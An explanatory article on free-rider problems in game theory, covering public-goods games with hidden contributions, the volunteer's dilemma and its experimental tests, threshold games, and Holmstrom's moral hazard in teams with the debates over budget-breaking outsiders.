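# Free riding when contributions are hard to verify: equilibria in public-goods and monitoring games

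## What is a free rider problem, and what changes when contributions cannot be seen?

A free rider problem arises when every member of a group would gain if they all helped to produce something, yet each does better by leaving the others to contribute. Standard examples are street lighting, clean air, national defence and shared irrigation channels. A resident who never paid towards the street lamps still benefits from their light. The obvious remedy is to reward people who contribute and penalise those who do not, but this requires somebody to tell them apart. Often nobody can, or the evidence is poor or costs money to obtain.

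A public good is one that everyone in the group enjoys, whether or not they contributed to it. Free riding means benefiting from such a good while contributing nothing, or less than one's share. In *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cullity says that free riding arises when what each member receives depends mainly on what the others do, a contributor probably gives up more than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's. Cullity adds that a group can face this problem even when nobody in it is free riding. If every member decides not to contribute, the group never gets the good, so no one benefits at the others' expense.

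### Origins of the idea

David Hume described the essentials of the free rider problem in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, Hume wrote, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". A small group also makes it easier to tell who has shirked. With only two neighbours, one who has done his share knows that the other is responsible for any ditch left undug.

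Richard Musgrave made the same point about taxes in a 1939 footnote. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, calls it the first clear exposition of the argument in English. Musgrave was attacking the theory that taxes are voluntary payments for public services. When many people pay, neither a person who pays less nor the other payers notice much difference in the total supply, so paying less brings a gain "without leading to reprisals". If everyone reasons this way, the service shrinks. Musgrave assumed universal selfishness only for the sake of argument, and had written two years earlier that political action springs from both egoistic and altruistic motives.

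Paul Samuelson formalized the problem mathematically in 1954. His "collective consumption goods" are goods that one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. To find the efficient quantity of such a good, one adds up what all the members of a group would pay for one more unit and compares the sum with the cost of that unit. But nobody has a reason to state their figure honestly. Samuelson wrote that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). Hammond writes in *The Economist as Social Physician* that people can hide their true valuations in the hope of a free ride.

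Hidden valuations differ from hidden contributions. A tax collector might observe every payment and still not know what the good is worth to each payer. Monitoring games usually assume that players know what the good is worth to everyone and that only the contributions are hidden.

According to Desmarais-Tremblay, James Buchanan introduced the phrase "free rider" to public finance in 1964. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) extended the argument from states to groups of every kind, including unions, cartels and lobbies. Olson defined a public good as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from its other members if any member consumes it. Samuelson's definition instead requires that one person's use not reduce what is available to others. Textbooks now generally require both properties, a formula that Musgrave introduced in 1969. Exclusion matters more for free riding.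 A person watching a play takes nothing from the person in the next seat, but the theatre can still prevent free riding by checking tickets at the door.

Olson reasoned by analogy with a competitive market. All the firms in an industry would like a higher price, and they could have one if they all restricted output. But a single firm's restraint does not move the price, so a firm that restricts output alone just sells less. Paying dues to a lobby has the same structure. Olson argued that a sensible member of a large group would not keep paying for fear that withdrawing would set off others and sink the organisation, because the loss of one payer does not noticeably add to anyone else's burden and so does not lead others to quit. Even the state, with patriotism and a legal order to offer, has to tax. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest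 unless the group is quite small, or unless they are coerced or offered some separate private benefit. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who later studied how communities manage shared resources, noted that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

### A game with four members

Experimenters have turned the problem into a simple game. Four people each receive 20 tokens. Each decides, at the same time as the others and without consulting them, how many to put into a common account and how many to keep. Every token in the account pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. That figure is the marginal per capita return, what each member gets back from one unit contributed by anyone. A member who contributes *c* tokens when the group's total is *T* therefore ends with

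20 − *c* + 0.4 × *T*.

If all four contribute everything, *T* is 80 and each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. The group plainly prefers the former, since every token in the account yields 1.6 tokens across the four members. Its owner, however, gives up a whole token and gets 0.4 of one back. Someone who withholds all 20 tokens keeps 20 and forgoes 8, a gain of 12, and the gain is the same whatever the others do:

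| Other members who contribute all 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from withholding 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

An action is dominant when it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. Free riding is dominant here, so the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In that equilibrium, all four members contribute nothing and end with 20. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any one member can move from 32 to 44 by contributing nothing, which lowers the payoff of each of the other three by 8.

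The same dilemma exists in any group of four when the return is between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25 the group loses by contributing, and above 1 even a selfish member gains by contributing. CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation*, a chapter section in an open economics textbook, uses the example of four farmers and an irrigation project. A contribution costs a farmer $10 and raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. Each farmer would end $22 ahead if all paid, and each saves $2 by not paying. That $2 is a much weaker temptation than the 12 tokens in the game above, and a much smaller penalty would remove it.

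### A benchmark for behaviour

In laboratory experiments, people at first contribute more than this equilibrium predicts. Contributions typically start near half the endowment and decline as the game repeats. If each person in the four-member game contributed half, or 10 tokens, each would earn 26, which is more than selfish players would get but less than the group could achieve. In the two-player version, the prisoner's dilemma, CORE Econ reports that 20% or more of players cooperate in a single round, and about half do when they face the same opponent repeatedly. The selfish prediction is best used as a benchmark for measuring how much other motives affect behavior.

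One of those motives makes information about others' contributions important in its own right. Chaudhuri's (2010) survey of the field, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, explains that many participants are "conditional cooperators", who give more when they believe that others are giving more. They are not looking for a free ride, but they may still stop contributing if they cannot see that others are contributing, or if they come to suspect that others have stopped.

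Olson's claim about size has also been disputed. In a reply to Olson on the paradox of group size, the sociologist Pamela Oliver argued that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that when theory conflicts with empirical research, the theory is usually at fault. There is some laboratory evidence for her view. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* describes a 1994 experiment in which Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams compared groups of between 4 and 100 people. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no significant difference.

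This result is weaker evidence against Olson than it looks, because the experimenters held the individual return fixed as the group grew. Each token therefore produced a larger total benefit at the same cost to its giver. Olson was describing groups in which each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, and nobody notices when one member fails to contribute. Group size itself may do no harm if the individual return and the visibility of each contribution both hold up as the group grows, but in most large groups they probably do not.

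### Four states of information

How well a group can correct the incentive to withhold depends on what it can learn about each member. Suppose an authority, or the members themselves, can impose fines after contributions are made.

Free riding is easiest to prevent when contributions can be observed exactly. Withholding a token gains its owner 0.6, so a fine slightly above 0.6 per missing token makes full contribution everyone's best choice, and nobody ever has to pay the fine. A reward of the same size for each token contributed would work equally well, but somebody would have to fund it every time. Exact observation also allows penalties proportional to the shortfall. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that members who could pay to punish one another punished free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the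 group's standard.

The problem is worse when the group has only a noisy signal, a report of a contribution that is sometimes wrong. Suppose each member contributes either everything or nothing, and the signal correctly marks a free rider 80% of the time but also marks a contributor 20% of the time (a false alarm). Contributing now lowers the chance of a fine by 60 percentage points instead of 100, so the fine has to rise from 12 to 20 tokens to cancel the gain from withholding. Even if all four members contribute, each loses 4 tokens on average to mistaken fines, and their payoff drops from 32 to 28 unless the money comes back to the group. If the group uses rewards instead, one free rider in five collects a bonus for a clean report. If the signal marked contributors as often as free riders, no fine or reward based on it would change anyone's behaviour, whatever its size.

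Sometimes members can learn only the group's total contribution, which in the four-person game they can calculate by dividing the return from the common account by 0.4. If the total is 60, they know that 20 tokens are missing, but not whether one person kept everything or all four kept 5. In a group of two, as in Hume's meadow, each member can subtract their own contribution to find the other's. In a larger group, a fine based on the total must apply to everyone or to no one. If each member loses a little more than 12 whenever the total is below 80, full contribution becomes an equilibrium, because a lone defector would end with less than the 32 they would get by contributing. But contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because someone who expects the others to withhold cannot raise the total to 80 alone, and would lose tokens by contributing and still be fined. If one member defects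 while the others contribute fully, the fine reduces the three contributors' payoffs from 24 to below 12, which is less than the 20 they would have had without a common account.

In the remaining case, contributions are visible only to someone who pays to check. Each check may be accurate, but checks are infrequent, so the penalty must be large enough to make up for the times nobody checks. If contributions are checked one time in four, the fine must reach 48 to cancel a gain of 12. A free rider among three contributors ends the game with only 44, so the fine may be impossible to collect. Rewards have a small advantage here, because a contributor who stands to earn one has a reason to pay for the proof. The harder problem with fines is the inspector's motive. If everyone contributes, the inspector pays for checks that find nothing, so a self-interested inspector stops checking. Withholding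 then becomes profitable again. This cycle is the core of what theorists call the inspection game, which has no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices.

### Equilibrium by chance

When an opponent can exploit any fixed choice, players may have to be unpredictable. A mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player chooses at random between actions with equal expected payoffs. In a children's guessing game, for example, one player hides a marble in the left or right hand and the other guesses which. The hider loses 1 point whenever the guess is correct. The guesser wins 3 points for finding the marble in the left hand, 1 point for finding it in the right, and nothing for a wrong guess.

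No fixed choice is stable here, because a hider who always used the same hand would lose every time. Suppose instead that the hider uses the left hand with probability *p*. Guessing left then earns 3*p* on average, and guessing right earns 1 − *p*. If guessing left earned more, the guesser would always guess left and the hider would stop using that hand. The same would happen with the right hand if guessing right earned more. The two guesses must therefore earn the same amount, which happens when *p* is one quarter. By the same reasoning, the guesser must guess left exactly half the time, since a correct guess makes the hider lose the same amount whichever hand was used.

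A player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions, because if one paid more, the player would do better to take it every time. Each player's probabilities must keep the other player indifferent, so they depend on the other player's payoffs. If the guesser's prize for the left hand rises from 3 to 9, the guesser still guesses left half the time in equilibrium, but the hider uses the left hand one time in ten instead of one in four. Critics reasonably ask why an indifferent person would bother to mix in exactly the right proportions. One common answer is to read the probabilities as the shares of a large population who choose each action, with no individual randomising.

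The four-member token game has no mixed equilibrium, because a player who loses 12 by contributing is not indifferent between contributing and not. Players randomize in equilibrium only if contributing is better in some circumstances and worse in others, and Cullity points out that many real free rider problems are like this. For example, a citizen may gladly avoid paying towards a police force that millions of others support, but join a local vigilante group where there are no police.

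## What happens when one contributor is enough for everyone?

When a single contribution produces the whole good, withholding is no longer the best choice whatever the others do, as it was in the four-member token game. If a pipe bursts in a shared stairwell, one call to a plumber helps every tenant. Each tenant would rather a neighbour called, but would call if sure that nobody else would. Raising an alarm, reporting a crime and punishing a free rider can all have this structure.

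The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of *n* members receives a benefit *U* if at least one of them volunteers. Every volunteer gives up *K* in full, where *K* is less than *U*, and extra volunteers don't increase the benefit. The members decide at the same time, without talking.

| | Nobody else volunteers | Somebody else volunteers |
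|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | *U* − *K* | *U* − *K* |
| Withhold | 0 | *U* |

If *U* is 10 and *K* is 5, a volunteer ends with 5 for certain, while a member who withholds ends with either 10 or 0. Withholding is better only if somebody else volunteers, so neither action is dominant. Volunteering is the cautious choice, or maximin strategy, because it guarantees 5, while withholding can leave a member with 0.

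### Who should volunteer?

The game has *n* equilibria in which the players make fixed choices, each with exactly one volunteer. That member would lose *U* − *K* by backing out, and nobody else would gain by volunteering because the good is already assured. These equilibria are also efficient, since the group gets the good from a single contribution.

These equilibria differ in who contributes. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, describes this as a bargaining problem, because each member prefers the equilibria in which somebody else volunteers. If the members are alike and cannot talk, they have no way to settle on the same equilibrium. Two may volunteer, wasting one contribution, or all may wait for each other and get nothing.

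The members would do much better if they could talk and draw lots to choose the contributor. Each would then have an expected payoff of *U* − *K*/*n*, or 9 in a group of five with the numbers above. Nobody would have to check that the chosen person contributed, because reneging would cut that person's payoff from 5 to 0. Breaking a promise to contribute in the token game carries no such loss. Diekmann concluded that only the version with free communication has a definitive answer to what a rational player should do.

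### The mixed equilibrium

When members cannot communicate, theorists usually look for an equilibrium in which all of them follow the same strategy. Members must randomise in such an equilibrium, because each would prefer to withhold if all the others volunteered and to volunteer if all the others withheld.

Suppose each member volunteers with probability *p*. A volunteer gets *U* − *K*. A member who withholds gets *U* unless the *n* − 1 others all withhold too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The two actions pay equally well when

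*U* − *K* = *U* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)].

This simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *K*/*U*, and so

*p* = 1 − (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The group goes without the good if all *n* members withhold. The probability of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or

(*K*/*U*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

When the cost is half the benefit, the formulas give these values:

| Group size | Chance that a given member volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
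|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

In a larger group, each member does less and, more surprisingly, the group as a whole does worse, even though more people could step in. Members will randomise only if each faces a probability of exactly *K*/*U* that none of the others volunteers, whatever the group's size. The group fails only if the remaining member also withholds, so the chance of failure is *K*/*U* multiplied by 1 − *p*. As the group grows, *p* shrinks towards zero and the chance of failure rises towards *K*/*U*. Olson's large groups failed partly because each member's share of the benefit was small, but in Diekmann's game larger groups fail more often even though everyone gets the full *U* however many people share it.

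The equilibrium also leaves each member with a low expected payoff. Volunteering and withholding give the same payoff on average, so each member expects only *U* − *K*, the payoff from volunteering for certain. Five members with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5 would do just as well if all five volunteered, even though four contributions would be wasted. If each volunteered with a probability of about 0.44, their expected payoff would rise to about 7.25. Raub recounts that Diekmann called this rule "superrational", after Douglas Hofstadter's term for choosing as though everyone else will reason the same way. The rule is not an equilibrium, though, because a member who withheld while the other four followed it could expect 9.

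### Large groups in the laboratory

Diekmann's model offered an explanation for the bystander effect. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, an assistant faked a seizure, and subjects were less likely to report it when they believed more people were present. But each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment did not directly measure whether a victim is less likely to get help from a larger group.

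*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested both predictions with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia. They played once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, and knew their group's size. If at least one member volunteered, everyone in the group earned €10. Volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The table compares the share of participants who volunteered with the equilibrium prediction.

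| Group size | Cost €5, predicted | Cost €5, observed | Cost €8, predicted | Cost €8, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

Only the groups of three with the lower cost came close to the prediction. In the other groups, people volunteered much more often than predicted, and the rate did not fall steadily as groups grew. The higher cost significantly reduced volunteering only in groups of three. Nine people volunteered in each group of 39, where the equilibrium predicts fewer than one. Kopányi-Peuker found no significant departure from equilibrium in these groups, perhaps because there were so few observations.

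Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In equilibrium, about half of these groups would have had none when volunteering cost €5, and about four fifths when it cost €8. Groups of three succeeded 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. The groups of 15 with the higher cost were a little lucky, since about one in six such groups should fail at a volunteering rate of 11%. Luck matters far less in a group of 100 where a fifth of the members volunteer, so having only one group of that size at each cost is not a serious weakness.

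The groups still gained from the surplus of volunteers, despite its expense. Groups of 15 earned 1.8 times the equilibrium payoff at the lower cost of volunteering and over 4.5 times at the higher cost. But the volunteers would usually have earned more by withholding. If each of the other 14 members volunteers 20% of the time, the chance that none of them does is about 4%, so withholding earns about €9.56 on average, compared with €5 for volunteering.

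Some volunteers may have underestimated how many others would volunteer. In a questionnaire afterwards, they agreed more strongly that they had wanted to secure some earnings for themselves than that they had wanted to make everybody better off. Economics students volunteered less than others, and women more than men. Participants in Valencia volunteered more than those in Amsterdam, but the difference disappeared once Kopányi-Peuker controlled for field of study.

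People who play only once have no chance to learn, and Kopányi-Peuker suggests that repetition might reduce excess volunteering. Repetition does not seem to eliminate it. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had participants play 20 times in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. Other experiments have often found both results.

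One explanation is that people make mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better-paying actions more often but not always, can predict that larger groups succeed more often, because with enough people somebody is likely to volunteer. Guha, in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, instead assumes that some members always judge an action by its worst outcome. Both explanations rely on a large group needing only a small share of its members to volunteer. If 5% of the population always volunteered, a random group of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

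Some people may also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group, then gave those who received it 30 seconds to volunteer to compensate the member who didn't. Only the first volunteer paid. Anyone who only wanted that member compensated had a reason to wait, so the experimenters took volunteering at the first possible instant as a sign of wanting to do it oneself. When helping was anonymous, 22% of subjects did this at a cost of $1 and 15% at a cost of $4. With public recognition, the figures were 36% and 19%. The result shows that the motive exists, but not how much of the volunteering in Diekmann's game it explains, because these subjects had no monetary benefit of their own to protect.

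### When the good needs several contributors

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, extended the one-contributor case to a game in which the group gets the good only if at least *m* members pay a fixed contribution. It is an equilibrium for exactly *m* members to contribute, because the good would be lost if any of them stopped. If *m* is greater than one, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a lone contribution would be wasted.

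In the mixed equilibria, a contribution makes a difference only if exactly *m* − 1 of the other members contribute. The probability of this must equal *K*/*U* for members to be indifferent. Suppose a group of four needs two contributors and the cost is a fifth of the benefit. Each member must then face a 20% chance that exactly one of the other three contributes:

3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.2.

The equation has two solutions, contribution rates of about 8% and 69%. At the lower rate the group gets the good only about 3% of the time, compared with 91% at the higher rate. The lower rate is also unstable. If members contributed slightly more often, each contribution would be more likely to decide whether the group gets the good, which would lead more members to contribute and push the rate up towards 69%. If they contributed slightly less often, the rate would fall to zero.

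Contributors in this game risk paying for nothing, and a refund when the group misses its target removes that risk. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that every mixed equilibrium without refunds has a corresponding one with refunds in which more members contribute on average. Even with refunds, members may hold back in the hope that enough others will pay.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, studied what happens as the group grows while the required number of contributors stays the same. They considered the best equilibrium in which all members follow the same strategy. If more than one contributor is required, each member's probability of contributing, the group's chance of success and the expected payoff all fall as members join, whereas in Diekmann's game the payoff stayed constant. Cooperation can also stop abruptly. If a group needs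 six contributors and the cost is a fifth of the benefit, some cooperation is possible with up to 22 members, but with 23 the only such equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes. If the cost were below about 17.5% of the benefit, a group of any size could sustain some cooperation.

Sometimes the number of contributors needed grows with the group. For example, an organisation's computers may be safe only if no more than a few employees ignore the security rules, however many employees it has. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, found that in the better stable equilibrium of such a game, each member's probability of contributing rises with group size and approaches one. But the expected payoff falls, and in a very large group even a little initial shirking leads everybody to shirk.

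### When volunteering costs some people more

In Diekmann's first model, everyone has the same cost. When costs differ, the mixed equilibrium is strange, because the person with the lower cost volunteers less often. Suppose that two people each value the good at 100, and that providing it would cost Anna 20 and Ben 80. Ben gets 20 by volunteering, so he is indifferent between volunteering and free riding only if Anna volunteers 20% of the time. Anna gets 80 by volunteering, so she is indifferent only if Ben volunteers 80% of the time. Anna therefore free rides 80% of the time and Ben 20%, even though she could provide the good at a lower cost.

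Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gives the example of three bystanders who see somebody drowning when only one of them can swim. The mixed equilibrium implies that the non-swimmers should jump in. Diekmann tested the prediction on students in Mannheim, using several combinations of costs. With costs of 20 and 80, the predicted rates of withholding were 80% for the low-cost player and 20% for the high-cost player, but 16% of low-cost players and 93% of high-cost players withheld.

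The students seem to have treated the difference in cost as a clue to who should act. Thomas Schelling had argued that people can coordinate without talking when one solution stands out. Here the obvious solution is for the person with the lower cost to volunteer, which is one of the game's pure equilibria. A visible difference between members can therefore make coordination easier.

The clue worked less well in groups of five with a small difference in cost. When one member had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, 70% of the low-cost players withheld, compared with 44% of the others. Diekmann suspected that the 44% was an outlier. In *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019) later found that the idea that the person with the lower cost will volunteer does not always hold.

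Costs may also be private. Each member can then volunteer if their own cost is low enough, and their choice looks random to the others. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that as such a group grows, the probability of getting the good may fall, but no member's expected payoff falls, and members with high costs gain. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost. Most earlier work judged the effect of group size by the probability of getting the good, which can be a misleading measure of how well the members fare.

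### When volunteers share the cost

Each volunteer's cost may be lower when several people volunteer together. Weesie and Franzen (1998) studied a version in which volunteers split a fixed cost equally. Each member is more likely to volunteer than in Diekmann's game, but larger groups still fail more often. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes a much steeper drop, in which each volunteer's cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. If a lone volunteer's cost is a tenth of the benefit, each volunteer's cost would be a hundredth of it with two volunteers and a thousandth with three. Whistleblowing may work somewhat like this, since an employer can retaliate against one employee more easily than against ten.

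With savings this steep, larger groups can succeed more often, even though each member is still less likely to volunteer. If a lone volunteer's cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers falls from about 0.012% in a group of two to 0.002% in a group of five. In Diekmann's game, it rises from 1% to 5.6%. But the improvement depends on a low cost. If a lone volunteer's cost is half the benefit, the chance of failure rises from 11% to 20% as the group grows from two to five, though this is still lower than the 25% and 42% in Diekmann's game. The groups that benefit from growing are therefore mostly those that would rarely have failed anyway. Cost sharing also can't explain why Kopányi-Peuker's large groups did so well, because each of their volunteers bore the full cost.

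## Can a group reward effort if it sees only the total result?

A volunteer either acts or doesn't, but in most joint work people choose how much effort to put in. In a small firm with four partners, for example, the year's revenue depends on how hard each of them works. The partners can all see the revenue but not one another's effort, so they can't tell who caused a poor year. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmstrom asked whether any way of dividing the revenue could lead all the partners to work as hard as the group would want.

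Holmstrom found that no way of dividing the output can do this if the group shares out exactly what it produces. Under this condition, which economists call budget balance, the members cannot destroy output, give it away or top it up from outside. The basic model leaves out luck, so the same efforts always produce the same output. Each member cares only about their pay minus the cost of their own effort.

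### Why sharing weakens effort

Suppose that output is the sum of the members' efforts, and that an effort of *e* costs the member who makes it *e*²/2. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to output, but it costs more the harder the member is already working. The group does best when each member's effort is *e* = 1, where a little more effort costs as much as it adds. Four members then produce 4 at a total cost of 2, for a surplus of 2.

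If the four share output equally, each receives only a quarter of whatever their own effort adds. Each therefore maximises

(total output)/4 − *e*²/2

and stops at *e* = 1/4. Output is 1, the total cost is 0.125 and the surplus is 0.875 instead of 2. Effort doesn't fall to zero, as contributions do in the token game, because the first small amounts of effort cost almost nothing.

In a group of *n* with equal shares, each member's effort is 1/*n* and the total surplus is 1 − 1/(2*n*). The surplus stays below 1 however many people join, although the group could have had *n*/2. A hundred members produce a surplus of 0.995 instead of 50. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further in this example. If one member receives all the output, that member works at the efficient level, the others stop working, and the surplus is 0.5.

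In large firms, a member's share can be tiny. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont announced a plan that tied pay in its fibres division to the division's profit. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organisation"), calculates that if a marketing manager there cut $10,000 from the advertising budget and half the saving went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, her own bonus would rise by 25 cents.

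### The impossibility proof

Let *s*ᵢ(*x*) be the pay of member *i* when output is *x*, and suppose that pay changes smoothly with output. A member works until the pay from a little more effort equals its cost:

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) × marginal product = marginal cost.

Efficiency requires that

marginal product = marginal cost.

Both equations can hold only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1, so each member must receive all of any extra output. But under budget balance the members' pay adds up to *x*, so their shares of any extra output add up to 1, and they cannot each receive all of it unless the group has only one member.

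This argument doesn't rule out a contract in which pay drops suddenly at some level of output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, explains why sudden drops don't help. Suppose all four members are working at 1 and one of them cuts back to 0.9. That person saves 0.095 in effort, and output falls from 4 to 3.9. Nobody knows who cut back, so to deter all four, everyone's pay must be at least 0.095 lower at 3.9 than at 4. Those cuts add up to at least 0.38, but output has fallen by only 0.1. The group would have to withhold at least 0.28 from its members, which budget balance forbids.

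### A penalty for the whole group

A simple contract works if the members are allowed to throw output away. If the group reaches the efficient output, each member receives a fixed amount larger than the cost of efficient effort, and otherwise nothing. In the example, each could receive 1 if output is at least 4. A member who works at 1 is left with 0.5 after the cost of effort. Cutting back even slightly forfeits the whole payment, so the best alternative is to do no work and end with 0. Full effort is therefore an equilibrium, in which the group never has to destroy any output.

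As with the group fine in the token game, another equilibrium is for nobody to work. The members may also reach the target by splitting the work unfairly. If three work at 1.2 and one at 0.4, they produce exactly 4, and none of the three can ease off without losing everything. Each of the three ends with 0.28, while the free rider ends with 0.92.

An employer may therefore want a scheme in which working is the only equilibrium. *Monitoring Teams*, a theoretical article, considers an employer who can divide workers into teams and get a signal of each team's joint performance. In the best arrangement, the teams are equal in size and each mixes people with high and low costs of effort.

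Group penalties also depend on a precise link between effort and the target. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* that the contract works because every member is decisive. If output also depends on luck, or members are unsure of the target, a member who works slightly less makes failure only slightly more likely, so members are again tempted to free ride.

### Who keeps the forfeited output?

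If the group produces 3.9 instead of 4, its members would rather share the 3.9 than discard it. A member who expects this can safely cut back on effort, so the threat to discard the output does not deter free riding.

Holmstrom's solution was to bring in an outsider who does none of the work and keeps whatever the members forfeit, and so gains from enforcing the penalty. This outsider does not need to watch anybody, unlike the specialist monitor Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had proposed ten years earlier. Holmstrom concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the people who do the work.

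Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that the outsider profits when the group fails, which could undermine the arrangement. In the example, the outsider earns nothing if output reaches 4 but collects 3.99 if it reaches only 3.99. The outsider could secretly offer one member 1.1 to contribute 0.01 less, and would still keep 2.89. The bribed member gains a little more than 0.1, and the other three lose their pay after doing all their work. If they suspect such a deal, they have no reason to work. Eswaran and Kotwal thought this might explain why firms spend so much on supervision when a group penalty would cost almost nothing to run.

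An outsider who controls the accounts may be able to cheat the group without an accomplice. A union representative at DuPont reported that many workers feared management would write down profits so that the year's target would be missed. Appointing a second outsider to monitor the first doesn't solve the problem, 鵜野 notes, because the second can make secret deals too.

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied to this objection by designing a way of paying the outsider that removes the incentive to cheat. According to 鵜野, Gaynor also argued that members who can see the output can dismiss the outsider when output falls short, since a shortfall would be a sign of collusion. But dismissal is a weak threat to an outsider who earns nothing when the group succeeds, and a shortfall proves little when luck affects output. Andolfatto and Nosal (1997), in *Optimal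 Team Contracts*, argued that the objection fails if secret deals must satisfy the same incentive conditions as the official contract. That requirement is reasonable because no court would enforce the bribe, though an outsider with a reputation for paying might not need a court.

### Penalties that stay inside the group

If its members dislike risk enough, a group may be able to do without an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposed that after a shortfall the members should still divide all the output among themselves, but by lottery. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one member chosen at random pays a fine, and the others share the fine and the output. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one lucky member, who collects everything. If output is just under 4 and the fine is 3, a member faces these prospects:

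| Contract | Chance of paying 3 | Payment received otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoat | 25% | 2.33 | 1 |
| Massacre | 75% | 13 | 1 |

An equal division would also give each member 1, so people who care only about their average pay will slack just as they do under equal sharing. But risk-averse people would much rather have 1 for certain, which they can get by working. Rasmusen proved that such contracts can produce efficient effort if the members can afford large enough fines or are risk averse enough. The massacre contract creates the most risk, so it works wherever any other budget-balancing contract would.

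The group still has to go through with the lottery. After a shortfall, all four members would prefer to cancel the draw and share the output equally, but once it has been held, the winners would refuse to cancel it. Rasmusen proposed holding the draw immediately or, if the output takes time to appear, before anybody knows what it is. Members who had not shirked would expect the penalty never to apply, so only a shirker would object to an early draw.

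Andolfatto and Nosal replied that this works only under rather extreme assumptions about what can be verified when members try to renegotiate. They found that efficient budget-balancing contracts are again impossible without those assumptions. The contracts also suit work poorly when bad luck can cause a shortfall, because honest members would then sometimes face the lottery too, and the members it deters best would suffer most from it.

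### When the total reveals who shirked

Many law firms and medical practices divide all their profits among the partners, and they survive. Partners who work together for years can punish shirking later, but Legros (1989) showed in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* that some partnerships can do well even if the partners work together only once.

Holmstrom's proof relies on any member being able to cause the same shortfall. If the size of a shortfall shows that at least one person didn't cause it, the others can pay their fines to that person, and the budget balances. Suppose one partner's work adds 3 to output, the other's adds 2, and each either works or doesn't. If 3 is missing, only the first partner can be responsible. The token game with all-or-nothing contributions is harder because every missing contribution lowers the total by the same amount.

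Legros and Matthews (1992), in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, found that almost all partnerships can be fully efficient if members choose from a finite list of actions. Full efficiency is also possible if members' efforts are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, if the output of four people is four times the smallest effort among them, someone who works 0.1 less than the others reduces output by 0.4 and their own equal share by 0.1. They lose more than the 0.095 they gain from working less, so efficient effort is an equilibrium without any penalty.

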